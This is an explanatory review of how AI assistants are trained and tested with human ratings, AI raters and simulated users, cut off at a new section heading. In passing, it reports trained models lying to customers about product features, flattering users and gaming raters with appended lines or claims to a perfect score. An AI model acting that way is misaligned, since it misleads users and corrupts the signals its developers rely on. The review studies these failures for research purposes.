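Developers of AI assistants want answers that leave users better off, but they mostly train on ratings, which are given before any such benefit appears. A person compares two answers and picks the better one, and many thousands of these choices shape how the assistant behaves. When an AI rater chooses instead, its choices have to match people's, and people's choices have to match how much the answers help users.

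### How ratings train an assistant

The developer has a model write two answers to the same request, and a rater picks one. After collecting many such choices, the developer fits a reward model to them, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula converts the reward model's scores for two answers, *s*₁ and *s*₂, into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*₁ − *s*₂))

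The predicted probability that a rater picks the higher-scored option depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 1 gives 73%, as in the logit model of hotel choices. The training error for each pair is the negative log-likelihood of the rater's choice, so a gap of 1 gives an error of 0.31 if the rater picked the higher-scored option and 1.31 if the rater picked the lower-scored one.

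The developer then trains the assistant to get higher scores from the reward model. In a common version, the assistant writes several answers to each request, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Other methods train the assistant directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

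An AI rater can replace the person who picks between two answers. It can also score single answers against written criteria, and the developer can use those scores as the reward. An AI rater is usually a language model prompted for its judgment, unlike a reward model trained on records of what people picked.

Raters choose between actual answers, which a survey about AI doesn't require. But a rater usually earns the same whichever answer they pick and never has to rely on it, so the choice has almost no consequences for them. Some researchers still call such choices revealed preferences.

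Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold these preferences. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice in 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised the answer they had rejected. Developers record the original choice, so the 91% is not an error rate for ratings. More worryingly for developers, participants agreed with the existing labels in a public ratings dataset only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often make up a preference on the spot, especially on questions about values.

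### What people say they want and what they reward

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) lets researchers compare people's ratings with their stated preferences. In late 2023, participants from around the world said, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much each of several qualities in an AI's answers mattered to them. Each participant then held about six conversations with AI models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

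In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 29,347 of these answers, written by 21 models and rated by 1,396 people. They focused on seven stated priorities: helpfulness, factuality, good writing, safety, creativity, coverage of different viewpoints and agreement with the participant's values. Software measured 12 features of each answer's text. Seven were rough measures of the stated priorities. For example, the software counted numbers and capitalized words to measure factuality, and cautious phrases to measure safety. The survey had not asked about the other five features, which included length, formatting and refusal language such as "as an AI".

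Length had the strongest link with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points than other answers to the same message, after adjusting for the model that wrote them. The same increase in lists and headings went with 1.9 more points, and the same increase in refusal language went with 2.1 fewer. Relevance to the message went with 3.7 more points, but cautious phrases made almost no difference. The five features missing from the survey accounted for at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven meant to match the survey.

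People's stated priorities poorly predicted which text features they rewarded. For instance, people who considered factuality especially important did not give more weight to numbers and names. Priorities matched ratings better when Chen and colleagues replaced the text features with other people's impressions. They used half of the participants to estimate how factual, safe or creative each model seemed. In the other half, people who gave a quality higher priority gave higher ratings to models that the first half saw as strong on it. This link averaged 0.93 rating points, compared with 0.08 for the text features.

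Chen and colleagues consider several explanations for the weak link with text features:

- **Limited self-knowledge.** People may not know what drives their ratings. They may believe they are rewarding facts when they are responding to length.
- **Poor measurement.** The text features may not capture the qualities that people had in mind. Counting numbers and names had almost no relation to how factual an answer seemed, while longer answers did seem more factual.
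- **Averaging and general quality.** Other people's impressions are averages over many answers, which makes them less noisy. A model that seems good in one respect also tends to seem good in the others.
- **Context.** People may want different things from different conversations. Length mattered more after long messages and on controversial topics.

Poor measurement probably explains much of the result. If the count of numbers and names doesn't measure factuality, it can't show whether people reward factuality. General quality probably isn't the whole explanation, because the link disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with impressions of a different quality (−0.06 on average). Limited self-knowledge may also contribute, since someone can sincerely want facts and still mistake a longer answer for a more factual one.

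The importance of length may also be specific to this dataset. The models had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words, and about 13% of the answers stopped in the middle of a sentence. An extra 30 words may well add something useful to such a short answer, but this doesn't mean people prefer an 800-word answer to a 400-word one.

Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but their seven relative priorities did not predict this weight. A developer deciding how long answers should be may learn more by asking people about length than about helpfulness.

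### Predicting one person's ratings

Chen and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher. A model trained on other people's ratings, with no information about the individual, was right 65.8% of the time. Adding the participant's stated priorities did not help, and adding demographics and experience with AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. The most useful personal information was the participant's written feedback from other conversations, which raised accuracy by 0.13 points. Switching to a better general model raised it by 1.11 points.

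Chen and colleagues did find stable differences in taste between people, especially in how much they reward length, but six conversations are too few to measure one person's taste. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only about 0.02.

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants returned after two years to compare four assistants without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model. The second was further trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third also adapted to the participant's own earlier ratings. The fourth received a written description of the participant.

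On a 100-point scale, the model trained on everyone's ratings scored 4.3 points higher than the standard model, and the individually adapted model scored 5.8 points higher. Ratings from 2023 therefore helped predict what people would rate highly in 2025, but most of the benefit came from shared tastes. The written descriptions lowered the score by 3.6 points, largely because they led the model to give shorter answers.

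Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, studied a subject on which people disagree more. They surveyed 60 readers about their tastes and had each choose between the texts in 100 pairs of short literary passages. Three readers judged each pair, and their average agreement was a kappa of 0.14. Kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

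If both texts in a pair are equally likely to win, two readers would agree 50% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.14 means that they agree 57% of the time.

A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy, but this figure is probably much too high. Chung and colleagues tested the model on those ten choices after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best score. The best of ten sets of random guesses would average about 74%. The model's scores were not independent across rounds, so the inflation is probably smaller than for random guesses, but it could still be large. A simpler method without this problem was right about 62% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini did almost as well (61%) given only the reader's demographic details and survey answers.

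Chung and colleagues conclude that stated tastes have limited use for predicting choices. Some of o4-mini's accuracy may come from general knowledge of what readers like. When asked which text people would generally prefer, with no information about the readers, it predicted the majority's choice about as well as the best trained model, which was right 67.7% of the time.

### How often AI raters agree with people

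According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), early research found that strong AI raters agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers who compared pairs of working programs agreed 83.2% of the time, so an AI rater that agreed with either of them 80% of the time would nearly match their agreement with each other.

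AI raters often reach the human benchmark when they apply explicit criteria. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked people and a language model whether AI answers broke written rules. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared human and AI scores for the accuracy of answers, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) did the same for validity scores in a test of scientific discovery. Agreement was much lower in PRISM-X, where GPT-4o had to pick an individual's favorite assistant.

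| Task | AI and human | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations, *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) |
| Accuracy of answers, *Judge's Verdict* | kappa 0.78 to 0.82 | kappa 0.80 |
| Validity, scientific discovery | kappa 0.82 | kappa 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Favorite of four assistants, PRISM-X | 40.1% | 68.8% |

The range for *Judge's Verdict* covers only the models that passed its human-likeness test, so it doesn't apply to AI raters in general. In PRISM-X, the human benchmark is how often a participant's highest-rated assistant was also the one they ranked first. GPT-4o received the participant's profile and all four conversations, and random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

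Creative writing falls between these cases. In *LitBench*, Fein (2026) found that the best AI rater without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with human preferences between stories 73% of the time, while reward models trained on such preferences reached 78%. Training on human choices helped here too, but much less than with Upworthy's headlines.

Some comparisons favor the AI rater because they use an average of many people as the standard. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an AI rater's scores correlated better with the average of 16 experts than the experts' scores did with one another. But averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores, so the average is easier to match than one expert. A fairer test would compare each expert with the average of the other 15.

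AI raters are also better at comparing assistants than at judging single answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and AI ratings of text samples from 25 models on traits such as deference. For single samples, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait, but it was substantially higher for each model's average. GPT-4o's rankings in PRISM-X similarly nearly matched the overall popularity of the four assistants, although GPT-4o often misjudged individuals. An AI rater can therefore be good enough to choose between two versions of an assistant and still give unreliable feedback on a single answer.

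### Which biases AI raters share with people

In PRISM-X, people and GPT-4o favored longer responses to a similar degree. Both also favored sycophantic responses, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. Replacing people with an AI rater would not remove these biases, and checking the AI rater against people would not reveal them, because the two would agree.

Other biases are mostly specific to AI raters. Kirk and colleagues randomized the order of the four conversations, so without position bias each position would have won about 25% of the time. GPT-4o ranked the first conversation best 33.8% of the time and the last one 15.0%. People slightly favored the last position, at 28.6%. Developers can reduce position bias by showing the answers in several orders and averaging the results. An AI rater's tendency to favor its own text, which *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*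 also describes, is harder to correct. Later research links that tendency to how familiar the text is to the model, so using a rater from another company may not remove it.

Developers also can't learn how an AI rater will judge answers by asking what it favors. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models pairs of programs that differed in style, such as in the number of comments. The models often picked one style when reading a description and the opposite style when comparing actual code. Even the five most consistent models gave more extreme ratings than 73 human experts did.

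AI raters can also change their judgments when challenged. When Wu told models which answer they had picked and pushed them to reconsider, the typical model abandoned its choice 91% of the time. This matters more when the rater takes part in a longer discussion than when it judges each pair in a single step, as is common in training.

### Ratings and later behavior

Few studies compare ratings with what people do afterwards. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did so in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* for Meta's AI assistant, whose users can react to an answer with a heart, a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active in the second week. A 10-percentage-point increase in the rate of heart reactions went with 8% higher odds of staying. If half of users normally stay, that would correspond to about 52%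 staying. Thumbs up were linked slightly less strongly to staying, and thumbs down went with lower odds.

These reactions come from people using the assistant for their own purposes, so they are closer to ordinary behavior than paid ratings are. But sending hearts is only correlated with continued use. People who already like the assistant may both send more hearts and come back more often, in which case giving answers that get more hearts would not necessarily keep people using the assistant.

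Han and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict heart reactions. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when real users tried each version. They caution that long-term outcomes, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to predict.

PRISM-X compared participants' ratings of assistants with their behavior during the conversation. Asked a hypothetical question about payment, participants said they would pay most for their highest-rated assistant in 72.3% of cases. But the assistant they rated highest or would pay most for matched the one they favored in behavior, such as by writing to it first or most, only about 30% to 39% of the time. Two random picks would match 25% of the time. The ratings may still be right, because someone may write more to an assistant that keeps misunderstanding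 them.

In software, a useful outcome is whether programmers accept the code. *SWE-IF* (2025) notes that standard tests check whether code works, while programmers also care whether it is easy to read and does what they intended. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected such decisions on 2.8 million texts, including whether a project's maintainers added a proposed change to their code, whether a patent office granted a patent and how many votes a joke received.

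Spangher and colleagues compared two ways of predicting these decisions. One used automatic checks and written criteria that a language model applied to each text. The other used a model trained directly on the texts and decisions. The checks and criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable part of people's preferences in coding, math, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humor, fiction and peer review. Even within software, they missed 8% to 28%, depending on the task.

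An ordinary AI rater would probably miss more. Spangher and colleagues used past decisions to find the criteria and learn how much each one matters, but a developer who writes criteria without such data has to guess both.

### From AI ratings to outcomes

Suppose an AI rater agrees with human raters on 80% of pairs, and human raters pick the answer with the better outcome in 70% of pairs. The better outcome might be that the code works, or that the user finishes a task. The AI rater picks the better answer when it agrees with a person who is right, or disagrees with a person who is wrong. If its disagreements are unrelated to people's mistakes, the probability is

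0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.62

So an AI rater with 80% agreement may pick the better outcome only 62% of the time, when guessing gives 50%.

The independence assumption matters a lot. In 100 pairs, people judge 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and the AI rater disagrees with them on 20. In each disagreement, the AI rater either corrects a human mistake or makes a new one.

| Human mistakes corrected | New mistakes added | AI rater picks the better outcome |
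|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50% |
| 2 | 18 | 54% |
| 6 (independent errors) | 14 | 62% |
| 10 | 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 0 | 90% |

The agreement rate is 80% in every row, so it can't show whether the AI rater is better or worse than people. An AI rater that shares people's biases falls closer to the top of the table. If both wrongly pick the longer answer, for example, the AI rater corrects few human mistakes and disagrees mostly on pairs that people got right. An AI rater that checks facts or runs code might correct many human mistakes and be better than the people it replaces. To find out, a developer has to compare the AI rater's choices directly with outcomes.

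The kind of mistake also matters when a developer uses many ratings to choose between two assistants. Suppose assistant A gives the better answer in 60% of pairs. A rater that is right 62% of the time, whichever assistant gave the better answer, picks A's answer in 52.4% of pairs. Over 10,000 comparisons, that is enough to identify A as the better assistant.

Suppose assistant A writes shorter answers and the rater favors longer ones. The rater is right in 56% of the pairs where A is better and 71% of the pairs where B is better, so it is still right 62% of the time overall. But it picks A's answer in only about 45% of pairs, so more comparisons will make the developer more confident that B is the better assistant, when in fact A is.

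### How training exploits a rater's mistakes

A rater's consistent mistakes can do more damage in training than in a comparison, because training changes the assistant to get higher scores from that rater. Han and colleagues gave predicted heart reactions a small weight in training, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a test with real users, heart reactions rose by 9.7%. A larger weight raised them by 28%, but helpfulness scores fell more. Training too hard for hearts also taught the assistant to end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts without making the answer more useful.

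In PRISM-X, the assistants trained on people's ratings were also more sycophantic than the others, and people favored sycophantic answers even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. GPT-5.4 scored how sycophantic each answer was, so these findings depend on an AI rater.

The usual checks may not reveal a faulty reward model. Wu randomly reversed some ratings before training reward models on them. Reversing 10% of the ratings lowered one reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points. As more ratings were reversed, its scores depended more on the length of the answer. Wu then had another model write up to 64 answers to each request and selected the one with the highest score. When half of the ratings were reversed, which leaves no useful information in them, the selected answers were no better than answers picked at random. The highest score still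 rose with the number of answers, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of eight, whatever the scores measure.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show how training can make ratings diverge from outcomes. They trained a shopping assistant that could see the features and prices of three products, while a simulated customer had to rely on what the assistant said. The outcome was scored −1 if the customer bought a product that didn't meet their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product, with higher scores for prices closer to that of the cheapest suitable one.

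When customers rated the conversation before learning the outcome, training raised their satisfaction but made their choices worse, to the point that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two products had the screen resolution the customer needed. Before training, satisfied customers may well have been better informed, but the assistant learned to satisfy them without informing them.

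Liang and colleagues then let the customer see the simulated result of the purchase before giving a rating. With this change, training raised both satisfaction and the value of the choices. In a separate study, people who used the assistant trained this way also made better choices and were more satisfied. During training, however, language models played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the rating, so the method's success elsewhere depends partly on how closely simulated customers resemble real ones.

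## Simulated users for training and testing assistants

Developers use simulated users to test and train assistants because long conversations with thousands of people are slow and expensive to collect. Unlike an AI rater, which judges answers to requests that someone else wrote, a user simulator writes the requests too, so its mistakes also affect which situations an assistant has to handle.

### How a simulated user works

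Tau-bench, a widely used test of AI customer-service agents, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return an order. The agent under test talks to the customer, uses software tools to look up and change records, and has to follow the company's rules. It succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*).

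The simulated customer's instructions set its goal and tell it to reveal details gradually. It ends the conversation only when it has reached the goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* points out that such a customer can't decide against its goal, whereas a real one might choose to keep an order after all.

In reinforcement learning, the assistant learns from conversations with the simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave the simulator a goal taken from a real conversation, such as making a text more concise. The assistant received only the simulator's messages. After at most five exchanges, two AI raters that were given the goal scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the assistant's reward.

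Different errors in the simulator cause different faults in the assistant. If simulated users always explain their problem fully, the assistant gets no practice at asking for missing details. If they respond to pressure with more interest than real people would, the assistant learns to apply pressure.

Simulator errors matter in testing too, because they can change which assistant looks better. Suppose assistant A completes 80% of tasks when customers explain everything and 50% when they are vague, while B completes 75% and 65%. A simulator whose customers always explain everything would rank A first, but if half of real customers are vague, B is better, completing 70% of tasks compared with A's 65%.

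### Talking like a user

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in tau-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, always GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers were easier to help. A real customer might open by saying only that they need help with a return, while a simulated one often gives a full name, email address, order number and date. The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o.

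| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Politely worded | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues combined measures of conversation, task success and survey answers into an index of realism from 0 to 100. People compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic, which fits the evidence that post-training makes models less like people. In a small test, telling GPT-5-mini in its prompt how simulators differ from people made some of its habits more human but lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

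The choice of simulator alone can change an agent's score. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, the same GPT-4o agent's success rate on the shop tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%.

They then chose 18 shop tasks for people to try, three at each of six levels of success with simulated customers (0%, 20% and so on up to 100%). The simulated average was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% that the agent achieved with American participants. But the simulation underestimated success at some levels and overestimated it at others, by an average of 15.1 points across the six levels. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

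Chance explains part of the unexpected success on the hardest tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the 0% group were probably easier than they looked. But chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%, because new simulated runs of those tasks would tend to rise toward the average for all shop tasks, about 68%.

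The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. Its average error was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second.

Agents may do better with real customers than they did with the human participants. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62.2% of the failures to the participant, compared with 40% attributed to the simulated customer in failed simulated conversations. Participants can forget or misread an assigned instruction, such as which pair of shoes to return, but a real customer would already know this.

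The benchmark's definition of success is also debatable. Of the conversations that failed the benchmark, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study rated 70.6% as successful, and of those that passed, they rated 33% as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants could be wrong, since a customer can't see whether a refund reached the database, but the benchmark also rejects some valid ways of solving a problem.

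In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated users react realistically to bad service. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. One version of the recommender was helpful, and the other misread requests and dwelt on trivia. People reported more than twice as much frustration with the bad version (0.16 compared with 0.06).

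Some simulators learned only from conversations with the good recommender, either through fine-tuning or from similar conversations included in the prompt. When they were tested with the bad one, they expressed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. A simulator with only general instructions adapted less realistically, although its prompt included an instruction to quit if it became too annoyed.

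A classifier could tell simulated conversations from human ones 99% of the time. A simple classifier that used only words and word pairs reached 92%, which means much of the difference is in vocabulary. Simulated users may not need to match people's exact wording to be useful for training an assistant, as long as they react to its answers as people would.

### Deciding like a user

The participants in these studies were playing a customer or shopping as part of a paid task, and none had to spend their own money. Liang Chen's *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* uses real sales conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent and parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

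Chen stopped 374 of these conversations at up to three points, after about 30%, 60% and 90% of the parent's messages. At each point, a language model received the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent, then wrote the parent's next message. Another model labeled each message, simulated or real, as resisting, exploring, engaging, considering or deciding. Because both messages followed the same real conversation, earlier mistakes by the simulator could not affect the comparison.

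| Label of the next message | Non-buyers, real | Non-buyers, simulated | Buyers, real | Buyers, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 46.6% |

The simulator mostly turned reluctant people into interested ones. For instance, where a real parent wrote that they were busy, the simulated one asked about the price. The simulator did not add purchases, since 4.3% of non-buyers' messages were labeled as deciding for both real and simulated parents.

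Chen also scored the labels from 0 for resisting to 4 for deciding. On average, the simulated messages were 0.40 steps too interested for non-buyers and 0.09 steps too interested for buyers. The average for buyers is smaller than the error at any single point because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Simulated buyers were 0.20 and 0.28 steps too interested at the first two points, and 0.20 steps not interested enough at the last. Chen bases the conclusion that the simulator reproduces buyers almost exactly on that average.

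Telling the simulator that it may be uninterested, impatient or unwilling to answer reduced the error for non-buyers to 0.10 steps, but made simulated buyers 0.19 steps less interested than real ones. The difference between the two errors hardly changed, from 0.30 to 0.29. Chen concludes that the simulator had learned to act uninterested without learning which customers it should do this for.

However, even a perfect simulator would show such a difference, because it has no access to the customer's final decision. Suppose 100 customers have had the same conversation so far. Half now say they are busy, and 10 of those 50 eventually buy. The other half ask about the price, and 30 of those 50 buy. Of the non-buyers, 67% said they were busy (40 of 60), compared with 25% of the buyers (10 of 40). A perfect simulator would give the "busy" reply 50% of the time in both groups. It would therefore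 seem more interested than the real non-buyers and less interested than the real buyers, which is the pattern Chen found after changing the instructions.

The new instructions may therefore have fixed more than Chen concludes. Non-buyers account for 72% of the service's conversations, and in that mix the two remaining errors almost cancel, so the simulator is only about 0.02 steps too interested on average. The original simulator's excess interest is better evidence of a fault because it appeared with both buyers and non-buyers. A fairer test of the new instructions would compare the simulator with a model trained to predict other customers' replies from the same conversations.

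The study covers one service and has one author. Parents negotiating for their children may refuse more indirectly than other customers. No human checked the labels, although a model from another company produced a similar difference between buyers and non-buyers. The method can't measure how often customers stop replying, because it compares only messages that real customers sent.

### How training could reward pressure

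Chen also compared real and simulated replies according to what the agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real replies and 75.2% of simulated ones showed the customer considering the offer. After a neutral question, the figures were close, at 3.5% and 4.7%. These comparisons don't depend on who eventually bought, so they avoid the problem with Chen's main measure.

To see how this could affect training, suppose an agent can either pitch now or wait a week. If it pitches now, 20% of the customers who consider the offer will buy, and the agent will lose the rest. If it waits, 12% of all customers will buy.

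| Agent's choice | Sales per 100 simulated customers | Sales per 100 real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch now | 15 | 9 |
| Wait | 12 | 12 |

Training on the simulated customers would teach the agent to pitch, and the company would lose a quarter of its sales. The sales figures are invented, and the example assumes that simulated interest leads to a purchase as often as real interest does. If the developer rewarded the agent for interest instead of sales, training would favor the pitch even without that assumption. Chen did not train an agent, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

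### Whether a model acts as it answers

A developer might give each simulated user a personality to make it more realistic, then use a questionnaire to check that personality. This check is useful only if a model that answers like the target person also acts like that person.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that demographic personas changed models' questionnaire answers in ways that matched real differences between people. The same personas did not produce such changes in the models' responses to realistic user requests. One reason may be that questionnaire items make it obvious which trait they measure, while ordinary requests rarely do. This is indirect evidence about user simulators, because the models were answering users rather than playing them.

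Models' descriptions of themselves are also a poor guide to their actions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire statements into situations where a model advises a user. According to Chen's summary, the self-reported scores of 25 models did not predict how they ranked on behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also found that models' stable self-reported traits did not consistently predict their behavior in other tasks. Agreement with the patterns seen in people was near chance for small and medium-sized models and only modest for some of the largest.

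The size of the gap between the values models state and the choices they make depends partly on how researchers measure it. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, mattered more, then compared the rankings with the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the questions about values, probably because this removed weak preferences from the ranking. But when models could also avoid choosing in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation often fell to zero or below.

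Putting a model's own ranking of values into its prompt did not reliably make its choices match that ranking, and it made the match worse for Claude models. A developer who wants an impatient simulated customer should therefore check how often it complains or gives up, regardless of how patient it says it is. Describing the desired behavior directly may help. For instance, Suh and colleagues told some simulators to expect fast and direct answers, and assistants trained with these simulators were better than those trained with simulators that lacked such descriptions.

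### Simulators trained on real conversations

Another approach is to fine-tune the simulator on messages that users wrote. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained UserLM this way after finding that better assistants make worse simulators. With UserLM as the user, GPT-4o's score on coding and math conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues see this as a sign that realistic users are harder to help, but a simulator that wrote confused messages would also lower the score.

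In Zhou and colleagues' tau-bench study, UserLM sometimes confused its role and introduced itself as a customer-service agent, and its index was only 62.0. Agents succeeded less often with UserLM and three other specialized simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following complex instructions.

The same team later trained its own simulator, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets, then used reinforcement learning to improve it on 23 tasks. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 93.2 for its reactions to the agent in tau-bench, almost the same as the 93.5 for people. Its overall index was slightly below DeepSeek-V3.1's, so it did not close the wider gap.

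The reaction score compares how often people and simulators do things such as express emotion or use accusing language across all their messages. A simulator that complained as often as people do, but at random moments, could therefore score well. An assistant trained with it would not learn which of its mistakes annoy users.

Simulators, like assistants, can also learn to exploit the rater during training. In one task, an AI rater scored social conversations, and the simulator began inserting claims that its relationship score should be perfect. It did this in 20% to 25% of cases until the team added a penalty. In another task, where the rater subtracted points for errors, the simulator learned to give short replies such as "I'm fine".

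### Testing the trained assistants with people

Making simulators more realistic matters for training only if it leads to better assistants. Suh and colleagues tested whether it does by training copies of the same small assistant, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, with different simulators. One simulator was a Qwen model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned, like UserLM, on users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The rest of the training, including the AI raters, stayed the same.

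They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, story or personal statement with two assistants side by side. In each of at least five rounds, participants picked the better answer and continued from there. The table also shows the assistants' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, in new simulated conversations judged by the AI raters used in training.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with behavior-trained user | How often people preferred it to the original |
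|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained on role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained on behavior-trained user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training the assistant on the role-playing user raised its score by 20 points with that user and by 12 points with the behavior-trained user, but people liked it no better than the original assistant.

57.3% of the time, people preferred the assistant trained with a simulated user that had learned from real users' behavior to the one trained with a role-playing simulated user. This is the best evidence that learning from real users' behavior makes a simulator more useful, but the advantage is moderate, and the comparison included only the simplest kind of role-playing simulator.

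Suh and colleagues compared more simulators by testing the assistants trained with them on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist for the answer. Before training, the assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training raised this to 53.6% with the simplest role-playing simulator, 57.7% with varied personas and 61.5% with the behavior-trained simulator. A larger behavior-trained simulator raised it to 64.8%, while larger role-playing simulators brought no clear gain. The behavior-trained simulator helped most with creative writing and made no significant difference in math or coding, where a good answer depends less on what the particular user wants.

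The human test covered only writing, and participants judged the answers as they received them. Their choices, like the ratings developers collect, don't show whether the finished text served its purpose.

Chat logs have a similar limitation, because users rarely say what they think of an answer. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify users' reactions in WildChat. The model found criticism in 14%, praise in 1% and neither in 85%. A conversation also ends the same way whether the user got what they needed or gave up.

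Naous and colleagues tried to fill this gap by training simulators to write a private reaction and a rating from 1 to 5 before each message. The assistant could learn from these ratings without a separate AI rater, which cut the computation by more than half. The trained assistant met 41.4% of WildBench's requirements, compared with 39.8% for an assistant trained with a prompted simulator and a separate rater, and 28.8% before training. The difference between the two trained assistants is small, and no people tried either one.

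The private ratings in the training data were Gemini's guesses, not the users' own. On 909 other conversations that people had rated themselves, the trained simulators' ratings correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted simulators of the same sizes. An assistant trained on such ratings therefore learns from a rough estimate of what users thought.

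## Whether training should aim at behavior or at considered judgment

Suppose someone plans to watch one video before bed, watches six, and wishes the next morning that they had stopped after the first. A model that predicted one video would match the person's considered judgment but not their behavior. Whether this is a fault in an AI rater or a user simulator depends on the purpose of training. One view is that training should aim at behavior, because saying something takes little effort and people know themselves poorly. Another is that it should aim at considered judgment, because behavior also reflects impulse and habit. A third is that neither is enough without an account of human error or of what is good for people.

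### Behavior as the guide

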